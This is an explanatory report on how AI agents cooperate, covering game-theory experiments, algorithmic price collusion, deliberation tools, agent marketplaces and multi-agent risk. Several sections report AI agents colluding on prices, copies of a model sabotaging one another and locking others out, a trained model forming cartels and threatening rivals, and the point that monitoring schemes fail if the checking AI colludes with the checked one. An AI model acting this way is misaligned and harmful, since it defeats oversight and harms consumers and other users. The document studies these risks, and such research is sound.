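Whether repeating a game leads to cooperation depends on how every agent acts in every round. Some agent has to cooperate first, but GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. With three players, an agent also can't punish one defector without hurting the third player.

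Contracts move points between players, so one side can do very well at the other's expense, which the overall averages don't show. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. These figures varied widely between runs, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". The tests also enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost.

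Contracts weren't the best choice for every obstacle to cooperation either. In a stag hunt, agents only have to settle on the better of two equilibria, which gives each agent 5 points. They averaged 3.7 points with no mechanism, 4.3 with contracts and almost 5 with either form of reputation. Contracts weren't needed in this game, and they seem to have confused two of the weaker models.

### More information, less cooperation

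The fuller record lowered the gain from 32% to 23%, although in theory it should help an agent tell a partner who cheated from one who was punishing a cheat. The models seem not to have made this distinction. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Because partners change constantly, a few defectors can also spoil the records of many others.

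The models also did worse when the game was likely to last longer, even though a longer game should make a good reputation more valuable. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, they achieved 54% of the gain when there was a 70% chance of another round, and 32% when the chance was 90%.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that long records can also damage cooperation when agents keep the same partners. They had seven open models, most of them fairly small, play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the record grew. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds, and 21% when it could see 80. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or more.

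Liu and colleagues tested whether long prompts simply confuse models by replacing the record's contents with invented rounds of cooperation while keeping its length the same. Cooperation largely recovered, so the harm came mostly from old defections that stayed in view. The researchers also trained one model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-run consequences in a public goods game. After training, it cooperated more in all four games with 80 rounds visible, by 15 to 79 percentage points. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate.

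A designer who wants agents to use reputation might therefore do better to give them a short verdict, such as "in good standing", than a full history. Tewolde and colleagues left reputation systems with such built-in norms for later study.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Early tests suggested that models failed to cooperate because they lacked the ability. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which groups of language models drew on a shared resource, the smaller models used it up despite good intentions, according to Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. A year later, the concern was that better reasoning made models cooperate less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models from four companies with versions that reason before they answer. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model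 cooperated in a single-round game.

| Model, without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four that played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of its contributions. Choosing a model can therefore become a social dilemma for the agents' owners, because each owner gains by switching to o1 but they all end up worse off if everyone switches.

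Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave groups of seven agents a way to deal with free riders. In each of 15 rounds, agents chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment, while o1-mini contributed 5.4. People in that experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but the most cooperative models almost never punished anyone.

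More reasoning didn't always lead to lower contributions. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens on its low reasoning setting, 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high. It earned the least on the high setting, at 37 tokens a round, compared with the 40 agents would have had if they had all contributed nothing and never punished anyone.

By 2026, models with and without reasoning mostly behaved alike in games played once. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash defected just as reliably without reasoning as with it. They suspect this is because developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. Most models also cooperated when the rules made it worthwhile, and usually said they did so to maximise their own points. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play a repeated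 prisoner's dilemma, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Reasoning seems to make models less likely to cooperate out of habit, but has much less of this effect when cooperating earns them more points.

Information about the other player can help agents cooperate even when the payoffs stay the same. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), some agents learned how similar their benchmark answers were to the other agent's. Such signals could induce cooperation, even though the prompt reminded both agents that each was trying to maximise its own points. This is a weaker version of a program playing against a copy of itself.

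### Fair shares whatever the stakes

Newer models don't always follow incentives so closely. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models of the kind companies might run in large numbers: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the game, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with a probability they know in advance.

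If everyone pays a fair share of 20, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each can expect 40 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk of losing everything. The group should therefore pay when *p* is above one half and keep its money when *p* is below. At a risk of 10%, paying the fair share leaves each player 16 units worse off on average than if nobody paid.

All the models except Grok paid about 20 at every risk above zero, and Grok usually paid far more. Four of the five paid even when the risk was zero, where contributing can't help anyone. People playing by the same rules had responded to the risk, reaching the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

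The prompt called the pool a "climate account" and gave the players no goal. Neutral wording changed little. When the researchers added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff", Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid about 20 units at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted to the size of the risk under this instruction, paying 8 units at 10% and 20 at 90%. When the researchers asked separately, Claude and Gemini could mostly identify which plan earned more, but they didn't act on it. Strong risk aversion might explain this, but it can't explain payments made when there was no risk.

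Such habits can look like reliable cooperation until the partners change. Groups of Gemini agents always reached the target because each agent contributed exactly 2 in every round. Qwen agents usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. One Qwen agent among five Gemini agents could therefore leave the pool at 118, below the target, and 19 of 30 such groups missed it. Huynh and colleagues conclude that a model's success with copies of itself is weak evidence of how it will do with other models.

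They also found that selection can favour a model that makes groups less likely to reach the target. Within a group, whoever pays least always earns most, unless everyone is certain to lose everything. In a simulated population of six agents, selection therefore favoured Qwen. At a risk of 90%, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if each model was equally likely to be chosen. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. So selection helps cooperation only under suitable rules, and its effect may also depend on the population's size and how agents mix.

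### Beyond games with stated payoffs

In all these tests, the prompt gave the exact payoffs, and most games lasted between one and 15 rounds. An agent negotiating for a company would have to work out what the other side wants, perhaps over months. The models may also have learned the games in training. Tewolde and colleagues left out the games' names, but the four pairs of payoffs are enough to identify a prisoner's dilemma. The models did best in that game, and the researchers suspect this is because it is simple or so common in training data. A model that relies on an answer learned in training may do worse in an unfamiliar situation.

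The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, tested AI agents in situations closer to everyday life. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams entered agents. The situations were described in text, and the agents had to handle them by talking. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. In a fifth scenario, contestants on a reality show played games such as the stag hunt and could talk before each move. The teams didn't know the final scenarios or the other characters in advance. The entrant's agent controlled most of the characters in some tests and a minority in others.

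The agents scored an average of 0.43 out of a possible 1, and only five clearly beat a simple "rational" agent. The agents did worst in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

These scores provide little evidence about current models, because every team had to use Gemma 2, a small model from 2024 that sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer. Several teams also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so they may have tailored their agents too closely to those. The contest's method remains more useful than its results, because agents will also face unfamiliar partners and unstated payoffs outside the laboratory.

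### Agents that allow for one another's learning

Developers can also change how agents learn instead of changing the rules. If two simple learners play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, finds that defecting earns more, and ends up defecting. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster and colleagues proposed a method called LOLA, in which each agent takes account of how its behaviour will change what the other learns. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) gives a compact statement of the rule. In terms of payoffs, agent 1 adjusts its own strategy *θ*₁ to increase

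*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂),

where *V*₁ is its payoff, *θ*₂ is the other agent's current strategy, and Δ*θ*₂ is the change that the other will make in its next learning step. Because Δ*θ*₂ depends on *θ*₁, the agent can look for behaviour that teaches the other to act in its favour.

Suppose Row cooperates with probability *p* after Column has cooperated and with probability *q* after Column has defected. Column loses 1 point now by cooperating, but raises the probability that Row cooperates in the next round by *p* − *q*. Row's cooperation gives Column 2 points, so if another round is nearly certain, Column will learn to cooperate when *p* − *q* is more than one half. Row also gains 2 points each time Column cooperates, so a Row that foresees this learning has a reason to make *p* − *q* large. Tit for tat makes it as large as possible, with *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, and LOLA agents usually arrived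 at that strategy.

LOLA looks only one step ahead and has to know, or estimate, how the other agent learns. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA also assumes the other agent is a simple learner. This assumption is wrong when two LOLA agents play each other, because each tries to shape the other's learning without expecting the other to do the same.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed several of these limits. Its agent sees a history that spans many games, so it can observe the other agent learning without being told how that agent learns. The method credits each action with its effects on later games. Earlier methods gave these effects too little weight when learners updated their strategies on a batch of games at once, as they usually do. In a batch of 100 games, one cooperative move has only about a hundredth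 of the influence on the next update, but that update affects all 100 games that follow. Agents trained with the new method learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas, and in a harder one where they had to coordinate sequences of actions.

An AI agent that can influence how another agent learns can use that ability to cooperate with it or exploit it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one small language model to influence another that was learning from their games. In a stag hunt and a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, this influence raised the models' total payoff. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, the first model used it to exploit the second. If a company's agent keeps learning from its dealings, a better-trained agent could therefore teach it to accept bad terms.

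### Groups of people and machines

Many agents will deal with people as well as with one another. Experiments with pairs have consistently found that people cooperate less with a machine than with another person, a gap researchers call the "machine penalty". Distrust of algorithms may be one reason. Another is that people feel freer to exploit a partner they think cares less about how they treat it.

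*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, first posted January 2026) tested whether the penalty also appears in groups. The study put 236 people into groups of three, with a fourth player that was always a simple program. Some participants were told that this player was human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player had 100 tokens and could contribute to a common fund, which grew by half and was then shared equally among the four. Depending on the group, the program gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average contribution in the previous round.

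The label had no detectable effect on contributions. A test that the researchers added after registering their plans ruled out an effect larger than 5 tokens in either direction. How much people gave depended mainly on what they and their group had given in the previous round. The label also made no detectable difference when participants then played a single prisoner's dilemma with a member of their group. Excluding the roughly 19% of participants who doubted what they had been told about the group didn't change the results.

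Players saw only the group's total, which may explain why the machine penalty disappeared. A total of 300 tokens could mean one player gave nothing or all four gave 75, so nobody could tell whether the AI was free-riding. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label might matter again if people could see what each player did. Reputation systems and contracts depend on that information, so they might bring the penalty back in mixed groups.

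## What deployed systems show

Researchers have mostly tested the AI-designed taxes, allocation rules and mediators in earlier sections on simulated citizens or on volunteers with a few pounds at stake. Systems in everyday use have far more at stake, but people wrote the rules for nearly all of them, so there is very little real-world evidence about AI-designed rules. There is a longer record of mechanisms that people designed and computers run, and a growing record of learning systems that act in markets nobody designed for them.

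### Kidney exchange

Kidney exchange sets a high standard for designed mechanisms, and it needs no machine learning. Many people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to give one but is incompatible with them. Suppose Ann has blood type A and her husband has type B, while Ben has type B and his sister has type A. Neither donor can give to their own relative, but Ben's sister can give a kidney to Ann, and Ann's husband can give one to Ben. Almost every country bans the sale of kidneys, so people can't use a market to arrange this.

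In the early 2000s the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver worked out how to organise such swaps on a large scale. Hospitals enter their incompatible pairs in a shared pool, and software searches for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants, often with extra weight for patients who are hard to match. Most swaps involve only two or three pairs, because surgeons operate on everyone at about the same time. The timing acts as a conditional commitment, in which each donor gives a kidney only if the others do, and it prevents donors from backing out once their own relative has a kidney.

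The exchange still has a problem with private information. A hospital that can match two of its own pairs may do so privately and send the pool only its difficult cases. This protects its own patients, but the pool loses the pairs that are easiest to match with others. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues estimated in 2019 that fixing this and related failures in the United States could raise the number of transplants from exchanges by 30–63%.

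### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Pricing software is the best-studied case of machines that cooperate at other people's expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simple learning programs set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The standard version has two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, and customers can buy from either or neither. The table shows what the sellers earn per period if there are 100 potential customers.

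| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

If the sellers competed only once, both would charge 1.47, the Nash equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92, and customers would buy 73 units instead of 94. The high price is the sellers' cooperative choice in a social dilemma, since either can gain about 7 by cutting its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92. But if the rival responds by competing hard for even one period, the seller that cut its price loses about 11.

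The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates of how much profit it will earn, now and later, if it charges a given price after a given set of recent prices. After each period it updates one entry to

(1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best estimate for the new situation),

where *α* is the speed of learning and *δ* is the weight on the future. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random. A random price cut brings a high profit at once. If the rival then cuts its own price, the new situation is worth less, and the estimate for cutting prices falls.

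Calvano and colleagues found that the programs consistently learned to charge prices well above the competitive level, though usually somewhat below the monopoly level. When one seller cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time, and then all of them gradually returned to high prices. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they couldn't communicate except through prices. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, but remained substantial with three or four.

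The punishments matter because high prices alone don't prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs kept prices high even when they had no memory and so couldn't punish anyone. Those programs had probably failed to learn how to compete. A firm would soon replace software that made such a mistake, but would have no reason to replace software that colluded profitably.

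The main weakness of the result is that the programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to stabilize, although prices began to rise much earlier. With one price change a day, 200,000 periods would take more than 500 years.

### Language models as price setters

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for each firm in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each model saw prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or say that the rival was a computer.

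Prices again rose above the competitive level, and how far they rose depended on harmless-looking wording in the prompt. One prompt included an instruction not to undermine profitability, while another included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices were higher under the first prompt, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. When the researchers asked, models given the first prompt also answered correctly that lower prices increase sales, so the difference came from the prompt's emphasis rather than a lack of information.

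Fish and colleagues then tested whether worries about price wars were part of the cause. They rewound the simulation, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the simulation continue. The model set substantially higher prices. Such notes can therefore raise prices, but they can't be the whole explanation, since only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war.

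The pattern has persisted across several generations of models. The August 2026 version of Fish and colleagues' paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When they didn't, they watched a public list and matched one another's prices to the penny. Agents may also collude by dividing up markets, as they did with several goods in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

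### German petrol stations

All of these markets were simulated. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence from a real one, using data on German petrol stations from 2016 to 2018. Stations there must report every price change to a public authority, and pricing software became widely available in 2017.

No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these three measures shifted abruptly within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017.

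Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used differences in adoption between brands. If most of a brand's stations had adopted the software, headquarters had probably encouraged it, and that decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station. They then compared stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

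| Stations in the postcode area | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopted | No significant change |
| Two stations, one of which adopted | No change |
| Two stations, both of which adopted | +3.2 cents per litre (about 38%) |

The results fit reduced competition much better than improved demand prediction, which should also have helped stations without competitors. The timing fits slow learning, since margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then, each station was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which made cutting prices pointless. In the published version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the software.

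The study has several weak points. Some of the supposed adopters may have changed their pricing for other reasons, and the comparison between brands fails if headquarters introduced a new pricing strategy along with the software. Postcode areas only roughly match markets, since drivers can cross their boundaries. Nobody outside the firms knows whether the programs learned by themselves or followed fixed rules such as "match any cut at once". Assad and colleagues also cite a model by Brown and MacKay in which pricing algorithms can raise prices without collusion. The study is therefore good evidence that prices rose when competitors all automated, but weaker evidence that they rose because the programs learned to collude, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations.

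### What the law covers

American antitrust law mainly targets agreements between competitors, but a pricing program can learn to punish price cuts without one. The conduct alleged in the largest recent case was easier to recognise. Prosecutors accused RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, of basing its recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords. In game-theoretic terms, the software resembles a mediator whose rule benefits the players who delegate to it, here the landlords, at the expense of their tenants.

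RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, its software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to set rents, and may train on that data only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts. The Justice Department required RealPage to accept a court-appointed monitor and help with the case against landlords, but the company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Newsday reported.

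Renters did better in a separate case against the landlords, in which a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements (Law360, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, quotes a legal expert who doubts that this will end the disputes over algorithmic pricing. Several states are still pursuing their own claims against RealPage, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* gives their argument. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for a suit by the District of Columbia.

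Some states have also changed their laws. California's Assembly Bill 325, signed in October 2025, bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, according to Arnold & Porter's *Algorithmic Pricing Bans Go Coast to Coast* (2025). It also makes conspiracy cases easier to bring. New York went further on rents. Landlords there may no longer set rents with an algorithm that analyses data from several landlords, even if the data are public, according to Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms*. RealPage has challenged that law as a violation of free speech. Connecticut's restrictions on rent-setting software took effect in January 2026.

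These laws mostly cover a common algorithm or pooled data. Two firms could reach the outcome in Fish and colleagues' experiments without sharing an algorithm or pooling data, if each bought a separate language model and gave it only public prices. Prosecutors may still question such firms. In 2026, Justice Department official Daniel Glad told lawyers that "'The model did it' is not compliance," as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

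### Finding agreement across divided groups

Two widely used systems help people cooperate by looking for statements that opposing groups both support. On Polis, participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to one another, which removes one way for quarrels to start. The software groups people who vote alike, then highlights statements that are popular in every group. One of its measures of a statement's popularity multiplies the groups' rates of agreement.

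Suppose a group of 80 people and a group of 20 vote on two statements. In the large group 95% agree with the first statement, and in the small group 20% do, so 80 people agree overall. The second statement gets 70% agreement in each group, or 70 people overall. The first statement would win a simple vote, but Polis would multiply the two groups' agreement rates, scoring the first statement 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 and the second 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The large group can't outvote the small one, but the small group can lose influence if the software splits people into groups that don't match their real disagreements.

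Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber, and the government drew on the results when it wrote new rules. In 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss the future of their area, and an AI system summarised the results. Such cases show that many people will take part, but not what would have happened without Polis. Votes on statements also can't reveal whether anyone changed their mind, and a government can ignore the outcome.

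Community Notes, on the social network X, has a more immediate effect, because the notes it selects appear under misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes and rate one another's. The software predicts each rating as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ,

where *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, by the note's slant, *f*ₙ. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings themselves and doesn't need to know anyone's politics.

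Suppose the average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. If one side rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, a slant of 0.5 fully explains the ratings, so the note's helpfulness is 0. If both sides rate it 1, its slant is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5. X generally shows a note when its helpfulness reaches about 0.4. The algorithm learns the viewpoints, but people chose the formula and the threshold.

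In 2025, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues measured how notes affect reposts, using about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. They compared posts that received a note with combinations of similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the whole life of a post, because much of the spreading had already happened. Notes weren't assigned at random, so the estimate depends on how well the comparison posts matched.

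In July 2025, X began a pilot that lets AI systems write notes too. Human volunteers still rate the notes, and the same formula decides which ones appear. AI can draft a note within seconds, which should shorten the delay, but the note still has to wait for ratings from both sides. The figures from Slaughter and colleagues cover only notes written by people, and AI-written notes could differ in accuracy as well as speed. A system trained to win ratings might learn to write whatever both sides find agreeable, a worry critics also raised about the Habermas Machine's statements.

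### Markets where agents trade for people

AI agents may also help people find trades they would otherwise miss. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) had agents for 100 simulated customers deal with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with live music, and the customer's agent could confirm the music only by asking. If an order missed any requirement, the customer got no value from it but still had to pay. An order worth $22 to the customer and priced at $10 therefore gave a gain of $12 if it met every requirement and a loss of $10 if it didn't.

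When the researchers handed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. Customers' gains also fell when the number of search results rose from three to 100, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer, so businesses in such a market would do better to invest in speed than in food. Newer models may have less of this bias, and a designer could remove much of its effect by making agents wait for several offers before they choose.

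In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, the employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and Anthropic gave each of them $100 for their agent to spend. The agents then negotiated without further human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and 46% of the people surveyed said they would pay for such a service.

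Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which the deals didn't lead to real exchanges. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of these two markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

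Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively also set higher asking prices, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the instructions made no significant difference to prices. In Anthis and colleagues' simulated budget debates, by contrast, less cooperative agents had more influence. The employees knew one another, had volunteered, and had little money at stake, so the gaps might be larger when firms set out to exploit weaker agents.

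*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that people should design markets for AI agents before such markets emerge by accident. The researchers worry most that trouble among agents could easily spread to the human economy. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading is thought to have turned a fall in share prices into a sudden collapse. They suggest partly separating agent markets from the human economy, perhaps by giving them their own currency, so that people could control exchange between the two. But no single actor can impose this separation, and each firm may prefer to let its agents trade freely, so building the safer market is also a cooperation problem.

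They also suggest that agents could use such a currency to settle conflicts. If two agents are trying to book the same hotel room, the one whose user cares less about it could give way and receive a payment to spend on something that matters more to that user. This could leave both users better off, but it gives an agent a reason to claim rooms its user doesn't want. Vickrey and Groves designed their payments to discourage this kind of lie, and an agent economy would need something similar.

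### Incidents among interacting agents

Agents that behave well alone can behave badly in groups. Anthropic describes an experiment, inspired by something it had seen in real use, in which three copies of a model had to translate the same program into three programming languages. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some truces came only after one agent had locked the others out.

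Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity, and each flooded it with requests to get its own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Similarity does harm in this social dilemma because no agent happens to hold back.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson draws on several cases from 2025 and 2026 in which agents coordinated in ways their developers hadn't intended. He concludes that testing agents one at a time can't show that a group of them is safe, and that one agent's failure may quickly spread to many others. He also sees a tension in how developers train agents. Training them to work for a group may make them too willing to join a harmful one, but training them to resist exploitation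 can also make them behave harmfully. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation, it formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business. The behaviour disappeared when the company removed that training and some business-specific training. Two of Anderson's three main cases happened during security tests, and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for one of them. The third was a spying campaign by hackers. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users' agents will do such things.

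### What outsiders can observe

Records of real use show things that experiments miss. German drivers paid the higher prices with their own money, and the stations' software had a year to adapt, far longer than in any of the games with volunteers. But the firms chose whether to adopt the software, rather than being assigned it at random. Whoever runs a system can most easily randomize, as Anthropic did in Project Deal, but a company may have little reason to run or publish a test that could embarrass it.

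Outsiders often can't tell which firms use which pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, give this as a key reason evidence on such software took so long to appear. The law may also discourage firms from disclosing what they use. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients not to disclose anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could treat the disclosure as a way of colluding.

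The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* of September 2026 calls for standard identifiers, continuous monitoring and an incident-reporting system for AI agents. Identifiers would let researchers see which agents had interacted, rather than guess from sudden changes in their behaviour. They could also help agents recognise one another and collude, so it matters who can read them.

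## Whether cooperative AI reduces the risks from advanced AI

Today's pricing programs and AI agents that come into conflict do limited damage. Many researchers worry more about future systems that outperform people at nearly every task and act for rival companies or states. Nobody has seen how such systems would bargain, so the case that cooperative AI would make them safer rests mainly on argument and expert judgement, with some evidence from simple models and the behaviour of current AI.

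### Harm from obedient systems

The case for cooperative AI starts from the two obedient assistants that both defect in a prisoner's dilemma because each serves its owner. Clifton thinks such failures could become catastrophic, since more capable parties can destroy more when bargaining breaks down. His examples are wars, extortion, and social dilemmas that waste value for a very long time. He expects advanced AI to change how credibly parties can commit, how well they can model one another, and whether they can rewrite themselves or build successors. The AI needn't have goals of its own, because people using powerful but narrow tools could fail in the same way.

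In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) imagined companies that gradually hand management over to AI. Each company's AI serves its owners, and the companies that involve people least grow fastest. These companies eventually trade mostly with one another and slowly use up things people need to live, such as drinking water. A company that holds back loses its business to the others, so no single owner can stop the process.

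*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. On a Friday evening in San Francisco, three competing booking agents learn to make phantom reservations so that their users always have a table. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. Although every system has done its job, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

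Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguish three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail:

- **Miscoordination.** The agents want the same thing but don't manage it, as when one self-driving car pulls left to let an ambulance pass and another pulls right.
- **Conflict.** The agents want different things and waste resources fighting over them.
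- **Collusion.** The agents cooperate where other people need them to compete or to check one another.

Better cooperative skill should make miscoordination and conflict rarer, but it could make collusion easier.

Early habits may also be hard to change. If restaurants build their systems around phantom bookings, an honest agent that arrives later will do worse for its user than a dishonest one. Trivedi and colleagues define the "equilibrium selection risk" of releasing an AI system as the welfare lost if its release moves a society from one equilibrium to a worse one. If honest booking is worth 100 to diners and restaurants together, and general overbooking is worth 60, the risk is 40. This is a reason to work on cooperation before agents are widespread. But researchers who act early know least about what those agents will be like, and could help entrench a bad convention.

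AI might also help people reach agreements about AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) lists a grant of $213,707 to Harvard University for software that helps humanitarian negotiators work out which coalitions to build over several rounds of talks and extracts key facts from their case files. The researchers plan to test it with front-line negotiators as well as ordinary users. Testing it with front-line negotiators matters because most participants in experiments with AI mediators have had little or nothing to lose.

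### Alignment first

Many safety researchers see a more urgent problem in AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Skill at cooperating won't make such a system safe and may make it more dangerous. Some plans for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another's work, and those plans fail if the two systems cooperate against the people in charge. A related objection, which Trivedi and colleagues trace to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that people could oversee one well-aligned system more easily than a population of competing ones.

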